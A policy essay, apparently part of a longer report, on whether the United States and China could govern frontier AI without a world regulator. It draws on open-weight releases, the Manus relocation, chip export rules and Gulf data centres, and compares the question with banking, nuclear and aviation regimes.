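Open weights give supporters of national control a good argument. Every 2026 entry in the timeline of key open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) comes from one of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. The Chinese government could forbid both companies' next releases with a single order, whereas a supranational regulator would have to ask Beijing to give that order. Neither Beijing nor the regulator could recall models already in circulation, so the regulator would add nothing after a release.

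A Chinese ban wouldn't work for long if the United States did nothing. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If American open models stay about six months behind, one of them will match K3.1 Pro around the end of February 2027. A ban in both countries would work for longer, since the best French model is far behind K3.1 Pro.

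Each government also has a reason not to be the first to stop publishing model weights. Programmers and companies abroad build on whichever open models are best, which gives the models' home country influence, customers and some goodwill. If China stopped publishing, much of this benefit would pass to Amazon. The harm from a release falls on everyone with vulnerable software, in any country, so a regulator that counts only Chinese gains and losses could approve a release that is bad for the world.

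This favours a common rule, such as a ban in both countries on publishing the weights of models whose hacking ability exceeds an agreed level. The two governments could adopt such a rule without a supranational regulator. Compliance would be unusually easy to check because anyone can test a published model, but the test would come too late to undo a breach.

Because a release of weights is permanent, there is also reason to have foreign testers examine the model first. Suppose that over several years the two regulators face 20 releases that they ought to forbid, and have a 2 percent chance of wrongly allowing each one. The chance that at least one dangerous model is released is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent. If foreign testers examined each model before publication and caught half of the mistakes, the chance would fall to 18 percent. The joint British and American test of K3 could be a model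 for this if the testers were given more than eleven days and the host government promised to wait for their findings.

Such a rule would protect hospitals in third countries, but it would also deny those countries the best models that no foreign government can switch off. Two countries whose companies sell closed models would have made that choice for them. Brazil might reasonably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to the closed models, or at least to the repairs those models make possible.

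## Whether developers and data centres can move out of reach

If the United States and China both banned the publication of dangerous model weights, or made developers wait months for approval, a company might try to carry on in another country. Two national regulators would be enough only if developers stayed or the two governments could still control the ones that left.

A developer can move its legal seat (the country where it is registered), its staff, the data centres it uses, or the place where it offers its models, and it can move any one of these without the others. The estimates below are rough.

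| What moves | How fast | Main cost | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks or months | Lawyers and taxes | Governments where the staff, chips or customers are |
| Staff | Months | Pay, visas, and people who refuse to go | Governments that control exit or entry |
| Data centres | Days to rent space in one, a year and a half or more to build one | About $1 billion in chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP | The host country and the chips' country of origin |
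| Place where a model is offered | Hours | Lost sales | Governments where the developer works |

A regulator keeps some power over a developer that moves abroad but leaves staff or offices behind. A company that registers in the Cayman Islands but keeps its engineers in San Francisco gains very little, because American officials can still visit its offices, demand its records and fine it.

### Manus moves to Singapore

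Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research and report writing on its own. Its founders set up a company in Beijing in April 2022 and another in Singapore around 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. They released Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. By mid-2025 they had moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore, and they laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December the company announced it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

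Safety rules probably had little to do with Manus's move out of China, but strict American investment rules may well have contributed. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes how American rules in force since January 2025 restrict investment in Chinese AI companies. Investors therefore press companies with Chinese origins to close their Chinese entities, move their engineers and stop serving Chinese customers.

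On 27 April 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the order as a one-line statement. Both companies complied, although Meta is American and Manus is based in Singapore. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had produced since the sale.

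By October, Manus was independent again. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that its parent company had raised more than $500 million from investors including China's Tencent (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). The parent had also reportedly considered a joint venture registered in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong, so Manus may end up partly back in the country it had left in a few months.

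Chinese law allows the government to review foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. The order gave no reasons, but Chambers infers that officials treated the early research in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous project, so registration in Singapore made no difference. Nobody can appeal against the order. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, compares the Chinese system to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies and also looks at the substance of a deal more than its legal form.

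A legal power over a foreign company is of little use if the company can ignore it. Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on the remaining ties to China, such as the founders' families, the company's staff and data, and the buyer's business there. Advertisers in China brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, roughly a ninth of its revenue, which may help explain why Meta complied.

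Accounts differ on how completely Manus had left China. Morgan Lewis describes the original Chinese company as dissolved, while TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) names two affiliates in Beijing that were still active. If TechNode is right, the Chinese government had more leverage over Manus than it would have over a company with no ties left in China.

The NDRC's order also blocked only the sale of Manus and did not tell the team to return to China. The Chinese commerce ministry announced its assessment in January 2026, about half a year after the team had settled in Singapore. A review of this kind can decide who owns a company, but it can't make the company test its next model. Manus was easy to move because it had 105 employees in December 2025 and its product coordinates several AI models, which takes far less computing power than training a frontier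 model.

### Keeping engineers at home

Chinese officials have since tightened their control over people's travel. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, they can stop someone from leaving the country on suspicion of breaking export or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Bloomberg had already reported travel limits on leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In late September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

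Such limits can keep a frontier team from leaving together, but they place a heavy burden on the people concerned. They may also encourage young specialists to emigrate before they become important enough to restrict, a risk Bloomberg raised.

The United States has no general power to keep AI researchers in the country. Since 2022 it has required Americans, wherever they live, to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, but an American who wants to train models in Abu Dhabi is usually free to go. If strong American regulation drove people out, officials would have to control what those people could use abroad, mainly chips.

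### Chips that Chinese developers rent

Chinese developers have moved much of their computing abroad while staying in China themselves. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, whose operators could buy Nvidia chips that the United States barred the two companies from importing.

American law allowed such rentals at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

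BIS required a licence for advanced chips meant for any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese companies had nonetheless obtained Nvidia's newer chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that the requirement still applied, although the administration had stopped enforcing a later set of chip rules.

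The rule of 19 November 2026 extends American control from the chips a Chinese company buys to the chips it uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who exports advanced chips or passes them on needs an American licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
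- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip speed, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s.
- The requirement applies worldwide. It covers later transfers and changes of use, and chips that someone has built into foreign equipment.
- Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
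- Advanced chips also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies that operate there.

In 90 days, 760 H100s can do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in about three and a half years that much compute will be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP now.

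According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. It applies to a Chinese company whether it is training a harmless translation program or a dangerous model. But a safety regulator could use the same method to require a licence for any large customer without an approved overseer.

It is too early to know what effect the rule has had. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. If they are right, losing access to foreign data centres would slow Chinese developers considerably but not stop them.

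A strong Chinese regulator might find it convenient if Chinese companies lost access to data centres abroad. Beijing can already demand records from a Chinese company that trains its models in Malaysia, but it can't send inspectors there without Malaysia's consent. If the company did the same work at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could inspect it at any time.

The United States can also attach conditions to chips it lets into China. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists checks on customers and safeguards on remote access among the requirements.

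American controls on model weights are looser. The November rule formally abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for them. A developer can send its weights, its most valuable file, abroad in minutes, and the government would now have to rely on other powers to stop it, such as the disputed one it used against Anthropic in June.

### American data centres in the Gulf

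The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and both want to host AI. On 15 May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads construction with American partners.

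Almost 19 months later, on 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that builders had finished the first two buildings, which were about to enter commissioning, the tests that come before normal operation. The two buildings will provide 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned capacity. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the same developer is about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

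Power could limit the rest of the campus, which at full capacity might use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). War is another problem. After Iran named the site as a target, the Emirates decided to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report (summarised in Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). The Saudi company Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, but the projects in both countries depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

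The American government helped to launch the Abu Dhabi campus, so none of this is an attempt to escape regulation. The campus shows how slowly a country builds this kind of capacity, even with a great deal of money and American support. A developer that moved there against the American government's wishes would have to do without new American chips.

Still, the two buildings' 200 megawatts could run around 140,000 H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. That is more than four times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

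The Gulf states are also gaining influence over developers. OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies in the autumn of 2026, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A government that hosts a company's data centres and owns some of its shares may expect a say in how the company behaves, and an American regulator might not hear about it.

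### Threats to leave

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in 2024, arguing that a California bill requiring large developers to take precautions against catastrophes could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California. The governor vetoed the bill, then signed the milder law that has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

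These threats are weak evidence of what developers would do under very strict rules, since neither government imposed any. The threats may still have worked, because a legislator who believes one has a reason to soften a law before any developer relocates.

Withholding a product is much cheaper than relocating, and companies sometimes carry out threats to do it. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models. Meta relocated no staff and continued to develop the models in the United States.

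Governments use access to their markets to put pressure on foreign companies. The AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed ChatGPT's privacy practices in response, and restored access within a month. When the authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority gave DeepSeek the same order, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model.

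Conditions on market access therefore work well on a company that wants the customers, but they would do little to stop a developer from training a dangerous model it had no interest in selling.

### Which exits the two governments could close

A frontier developer that wanted to leave both countries would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, the power to run them, billions of dollars, and people who know how to train frontier models. A few Gulf states can offer the money and the power, but they rely on American export licences for chips, since Huawei has few to spare. If the United States and China both refused to supply chips to any country that sheltered a developer that had left, few developers could move anywhere with the chips they need. The two governments could agree on this without a supranational regulator.

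If only one of the two countries regulates strictly, the best place for its developers to go is the other. A Chinese team that found Beijing's safety rules too strict would get more chips, investors and experienced colleagues in the United States than anywhere else, and Meta's purchase of Manus suggests that it would be welcome. Beijing could block such a sale and keep some engineers from travelling, but others would leave. An American team would have less reason to go to China, where good chips are scarcer.

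A bilateral agreement could stop developers from moving to avoid safety rules if each government promised not to admit, fund or supply a developer that had left the other country for that reason. This promise would be awkward to make because each government would like to have the other's best engineers.

Once the chips are in a third country, it is harder to stop that country from sheltering a developer. Suppose the Emirates let a developer train whatever it liked in the two finished buildings. The United States could refuse to send more chips, but 140,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, well before the lack of new chips had any effect. To prevent the run, American officials would need the right to inspect the site or a way to shut down the chips remotely, and they would have to arrange either before the chips left the United States. An agreement with the Emirates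 could provide for that. Making a separate agreement with each host country is manageable while only a handful have enough chips.

Some supranational arrangements would still be useful. A shared record of large data centres and their biggest customers would combine information that governments hold separately. The United States knows roughly where Nvidia's chips go, China knows roughly where Huawei's go, and often only the host country can find out who is renting them. A common minimum standard for countries with large data centres would remove much of the reason to move, and the supply of chips could depend on certification that a country's oversight meets that standard. International inspectors would be useful where a host country refused to admit American inspectors, or where China doubted their reports.

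A world regulator that could issue binding orders would add much less, because it would still depend on the governments that control the chip supply to enforce them. It would add nothing when companies move their legal seat, since neither the United States nor China treats a company's place of registration as decisive. It might help settle cases in which two governments gave the same company contradictory orders, but that company would not have escaped regulation.

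The controls that stop developers and data centres from moving out of reach also affect countries that aren't helping anyone avoid regulation. Under the November rule, a Brazilian hospital group building its own cluster of advanced chips would generally need a licence from Washington, while a qualifying American company building in Brazil would not. BIS cites the risk that someone will divert the chips. Brazil, like any member of the public, can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

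## What banking, nuclear and aviation regimes show about dominant host countries

A few countries have hosted most of a risky industry before. In the 1980s New York and London were the two most important financial centres. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union owned almost all the world's nuclear weapons. Today American and European regulators certify nearly every large airliner. In each industry the dominant countries could do a great deal on their own, but they still ended up with some arrangement above the national level.

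### Banking: a rule that began with two countries

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want banks to have plenty of it, but capital is expensive. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, compares two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders expect a return of 50 percent, the first bank has to earn $2.50 on its assets and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. If a government makes its banks hold more capital, they may therefore lose business to banks in countries with looser rules. AI developers make a similar argument about strict safety rules.

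The United States faced this problem after 1982, when several Latin American governments could no longer repay their loans. The nine largest American banks had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to help pay for a rescue through the International Monetary Fund but demanded stricter capital rules in return. American banks objected that these rules would help their Japanese competitors, so Congress linked the rules to an international agreement.

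In March 1984 Paul Volcker, chair of the Federal Reserve, took the idea to the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries. Banks from those countries did roughly 90 percent of international banking when the committee began in 1974. Blom (2011), in *Banking on the public*, repeats an insider's remark that the members greeted Volcker's plan "with a yawn".

American regulators then turned to the Bank of England, which already used a similar method. After three months of talks, the two sides published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced a common minimum level of capital for all banks in both countries and expressed hope that Japan and other large economies would follow.

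Blom describes an implied threat by the United States and Britain to close New York and London to banks that operated under different standards, and the United States postponed licences for several Japanese banks. Japan's finance ministry didn't think the country's banks needed more capital, but it negotiated. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen greatly in value, and the ministry wanted 70 percent of those unrealised gains to count as capital. It settled for 45 percent, and the three countries had a deal by September. The Basel Committee's other members had little say until then, and some complained about it. The committee reached broad agreement in December, and central bank governors adopted the Basel Accord in July 1988.

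Under the accord, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8 percent of its risk-adjusted assets. A bank with $100 million each in American government bonds, mortgages and company loans would count none of the bonds, half the value of the mortgages and all of the company loans. That makes $150 million, so the bank would need $12 million of capital.

Scholars disagree about why other countries accepted this. Kapstein credits American and British leadership, along with market changes and a growing shared understanding of the risks. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord offered no joint gains. They say the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones and used its market power to make the old rules impossible to retain.

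The postponed licences fit the second account. But the 45 percent compromise let Japanese banks meet the standard comfortably while share prices were high, and Blom cites interviews that contradict the claim that the United States succeeded in pushing costs onto its competitors. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* also cites Alexis Drach's finding that most European countries wanted stronger banks anyway. The friendliest account at the time came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1987), which said that senior Japanese officials had already committed to strengthening their banks. It was hardly neutral, since the Federal Reserve was one of the negotiators.

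Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, explains why pressure matters more for some rules than for others. The American market is so large that American regulators choose the rules that suit them at home, and other countries react. The outcome then depends on whether those countries gain by copying the rule and whether the dominant country suffers if they don't.

| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by staying lax |
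|---|---|---|
| **Lax rules abroad hurt the dominant country** | Bank capital: market pressure spreads the rule, and an international body gives technical help | Money laundering: the dominant country applies political pressure, mostly through an international body |
| **Lax rules abroad do it little harm** | Company accounts: firms adopt American rules so they can sell shares in New York | Common rules are unlikely |

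Weak capital rules made a country's banks look unsafe to the banks they dealt with. Simmons reports that 92 percent of the 129 countries in one survey were using a method like the Basel accord's by 1994. Quillin notes that the accord spread this way without an enforcement mechanism.

Money laundering, or hiding the criminal origin of money, was much harder to deal with. A small country can earn substantial income from bank secrecy, and can charge more for it as other countries give it up. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated laundering as a crime. Congress then passed a law that let the president cut a foreign bank off from the American payment system if the bank refused to record large cash deposits and share information in drug cases. The law achieved little, partly because officials feared that other countries would retaliate or build a rival payment system.

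In 1989 the United States and other rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review each other's money laundering laws and publicly name countries with weak ones. Turkey changed its law under this pressure. Progress was slow elsewhere, and laundering was still legal in much of Asia when Simmons wrote.

AI safety rules could belong in either column of the table. A company in a third country that wants to sell software to hospitals has reason to follow strict American or Chinese tests, because buyers will trust the company more. A country that wants to attract developers avoiding those tests gains by keeping its rules lax, and it gains more each time a rival haven closes. The laundering case suggests that even a dominant country may struggle to deal with such havens one at a time.

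The Basel Accord also became less effective over time. Oatley points out that a loan to a heavily indebted start-up required no more capital than a loan to the safest corporation, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Banks also found ways to move their safest loans off their books. Regulators did not agree on a replacement until 2004.

Such a rule would become outdated much sooner for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would have fallen about fivefold in the eighteen months between the American-British proposal and the final accord, and another eightyfold in the four years that banks then had to comply. Oatley prefers detailed national rules under broad international principles, with an international review of each country. This arrangement, which is close to what Trager and colleagues propose for AI, would let national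 regulators change the details quickly.

The accord favored the countries that wrote it. A bank needed no capital to lend to the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but it needed the full 8 percent for a foreign-currency loan to Brazil's government. Blom notes that no government outside the OECD took part in the negotiations.

The Basel Committee has also been unable to hold the United States to its later accords. GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception* argues that the committee can only embarrass its members, and that the United States never properly adopted the second accord. Members agreed on the last parts of the third accord in 2017, but American regulators were still only proposing rules to carry them out in March 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* (2026). *Basel Under Siege*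 (Christie, 2025) describes banks on each side of the Atlantic asking for looser rules in case the other side loosens first.

The comparison with AI is weakest on market access. Japanese banks needed permission to do business in New York, which the United States could withhold, but someone who has downloaded an open model can use it without anyone's permission. The United States and Britain were also allies with similar systems of supervision, and regulators in either country could check a bank's capital in its accounts. The United States and China are not allies with similar systems, and their regulators have no comparable measure to check for AI.

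### Nuclear weapons: two rivals restrain the rest

US-Soviet relations in the 1960s are a closer match for US-Chinese relations now. By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, and both superpowers expected more countries to follow. In August 1967 American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), leaving the article on inspections blank because they couldn't yet agree on it. They completed the article in January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature that July.

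The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, these members may develop nuclear power with foreign help, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which work much like an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the government's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it tries to notice in time if that much goes missing.

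Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly a cartel between the superpowers and partly a bargain with other countries. Some countries want nuclear weapons badly enough that only pressure from both superpowers will stop them. If just one superpower objects, such a country can turn to the other for protection or supplies. But applying pressure is demanding, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most countries comply willingly because the treaty gives them something they want.

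The superpowers had a selfish reason to work together. According to Coe and Vaynman, both had early experience of nuclear-armed allies disrupting their alliances. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, and China had by then broken with the Soviet Union. An ally with its own bomb needs less protection and has less reason to obey. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries the United States persuaded or forced to give up nuclear programmes.

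Five more countries acquired nuclear weapons anyway:

- Israel never joined the treaty. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but experts generally think it has had them since the late 1960s.
- India never joined. It exploded its first device in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998.
- Pakistan never joined, and tested its own weapons later that month. Scheinman (2021) notes that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was selling nuclear technology on the black market in the same period.
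- South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991.
- North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

The United States didn't oppose all of these arsenals equally. Bell describes deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of public view, so Washington sometimes accepted secrecy when it couldn't restrain a weapons program or didn't want to make the sacrifices needed to do so.

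President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread. Nobody can be sure by how much, since some countries would have decided against the bomb anyway.

The IAEA gave the superpowers a kind of inspection that other countries would accept more readily than visits by American or Soviet officials. But until 1991, its inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites the government had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere. Leveson warns about this fault, where a controller relies on a poor source of measurements. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

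Countries can refuse the Additional Protocol, and the big suppliers of nuclear technology don't always insist on it. Gibbons (2021) finds little evidence that Russia and China press their customers to accept the strictest inspections. Egypt has refused the protocol, yet both countries have agreed to help with its planned nuclear plant at El Dabaa. Competition for customers can evidently weaken a common rule even when all the suppliers benefit from it.

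The political cooperation behind the treaty has suffered too. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes a two-week meeting of treaty members at which American and Russian delegates traded accusations about subjects from chemical weapons to Hiroshima. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry between the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the whole system. The treaty has lasted more than half a century, but it still depends on countries that may stop cooperating.

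Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of checking something physical. They can weigh plutonium to see whether any is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chips are physical too, which is why Belfield could base his institutions for AI on nuclear ones, but the same chip can run a translation program or a dangerous model.

Washington and Beijing also do not share a wish to keep AI from other countries, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. The United States is helping to build large AI data centres in the Gulf, and Chinese officials have celebrated models that anyone can download. Both governments might want to keep the most dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, which is the aim Bessent gave for their AI dialogue. But that much narrower interest gives them no reason to stop France or Brazil from building a frontier model under proper supervision.

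The NPT is least helpful as a guide to restraining the United States and China themselves. It doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to let inspectors near their weapons, because its purpose was to stop other countries from getting them. An exact copy for AI would require inspections of developers in other countries but exempt those in the United States and China, even though a model developed in either could escape control or reach criminals.

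### Aviation: the host country acts last

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, so most countries depend on American or European engineers to decide whether a new design is safe. The rules for this come from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which almost every country has joined. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, which writes detailed standards and checks how well each country supervises aviation.

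Several countries share responsibility for one aircraft. The table shows which countries held the main duties for the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

| Role | Main duty | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Country of design | Certifies the design and tells other countries about safety problems with it | United States |
| Country of manufacture | Makes sure each aircraft matches the design | United States |
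| Country of registration | Issues the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and can suspend it | Ethiopia |
| Country of the airline | Supervises crews, training and maintenance | Ethiopia |
| Country of the accident | Leads the investigation | Ethiopia |

Each country has to recognise other countries' certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, but it controls its own airspace and can keep an aircraft out. ICAO doesn't certify aircraft and can't ground them.

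Few countries have enough engineers to check a new airliner from scratch, so most accept the certificate from the country of design after a limited review. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake by that country's regulator then spreads to every country that relied on its certificate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made such a mistake with the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. As was common practice, the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the FAA's engineers did not fully understand what the software could do.

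On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a fault but allowed the model to keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public did not learn of that estimate until a congressional hearing a year later.

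An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators then acted in an unusual order:

- On 11 March China ordered its airlines to stop flying their 737 MAXs, nearly a hundred aircraft, and Indonesia did the same. The FAA told other countries that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.
- On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union suspended flights. The FAA said that it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft.
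- On 13 March Canada suspended flights, and the United States followed a few hours later.

The FAA said it changed its mind because new satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents were alike. Waiting for data had some justification, since two crashes can have different causes. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so it may have had less reason to spare an American manufacturer. But the same software had caused both crashes, and passengers in China were protected two days earlier than those in the United States.

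National regulators grounded the 737 MAX one by one, without an order from ICAO. This does not show that national control is enough, because dozens of regulators were exercising rights that an international treaty recognises. They overruled the judgement of the country that was supposed to know the aircraft best. If the world had depended entirely on the country of design, the aircraft would have kept flying until Washington was ready to ground it.

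Foreign regulators then took a larger part in checking the repair. Experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, the European Union and Brazil, joined an American review of how the FAA had certified the software. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020. European regulators did their own tests and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. To do this, the foreign authorities needed engineers, access to Boeing's information and the right to refuse approval, but they did not need power over the FAA.

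A right to refuse protects a country less well from AI than from unsafe aircraft. Brazil could ban a foreign model much as it could close its airspace to an aircraft, but criminals abroad could still use the model against Brazilian hospitals. Aviation regulators also had fewer than 400 aircraft to deal with, all of which had to land somewhere, whereas nobody can recall or even count the copies of an open model.

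Aviation also moves more slowly than AI. An airliner takes years to certify and flies for decades, so a foreign regulator's review can still be useful even if it takes an extra two months or two years. A foreign tester who needed two years to examine an AI model would finish long after stronger models had replaced it. Investigators of a crash have wreckage and flight recorders to examine, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

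### Why strong countries still made agreements

In banking, strict national regulation created the demand for an international rule. Once Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, lax rules in Japan threatened to put those banks at a disadvantage, so they lobbied for a common rule. AI developers under strict rules at home may do the same, so that their foreign competitors face an equal burden.

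The nuclear case suggests that rivals can reach such an agreement if both see the spread of the technology as a larger danger. But American and Soviet leaders had already watched allies build the bomb and become harder to control. No third country has yet alarmed American and Chinese leaders in that way with frontier AI. The two governments might wait for a serious incident before they cooperate.

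Dominance made it much easier to bind other countries than to bind the hosts themselves. Two governments drafted the NPT, two drafted the core of the Basel Accord, and most of the world followed. Yet the nuclear powers exempted their own weapons from compulsory inspection, and the United States has taken years to implement banking rules it helped to write. If an AI agreement is meant to restrain the United States and China themselves, that will probably be the hardest part to secure, and a draft under which inspections happen mainly in other countries would warrant suspicion.

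Aviation offers the most practical remedy, because other competent regulators can independently refuse approval. They catch mistakes only if they know enough to disagree. Third countries that want this protection for AI would need their own testers and early access to models. The host countries would have to grant that access, and the NPT and the Basel Accord suggest they would want something in return.

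These industries are not a random sample, since each is well known partly because it has an international regime. American and Chinese companies run most of the world's largest social networks, which no international body supervises. A few dominant host countries can therefore leave an industry without common rules for a long time, particularly when much of the harm falls on people in other countries.

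The Basel Committee, ICAO and the IAEA cannot force the United States to do anything it firmly opposes. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States has a veto there. These bodies have been useful mainly for sharing information, writing common rules and checking compliance. Their record is therefore better evidence for an international body with those three functions than for a world regulator with final authority.
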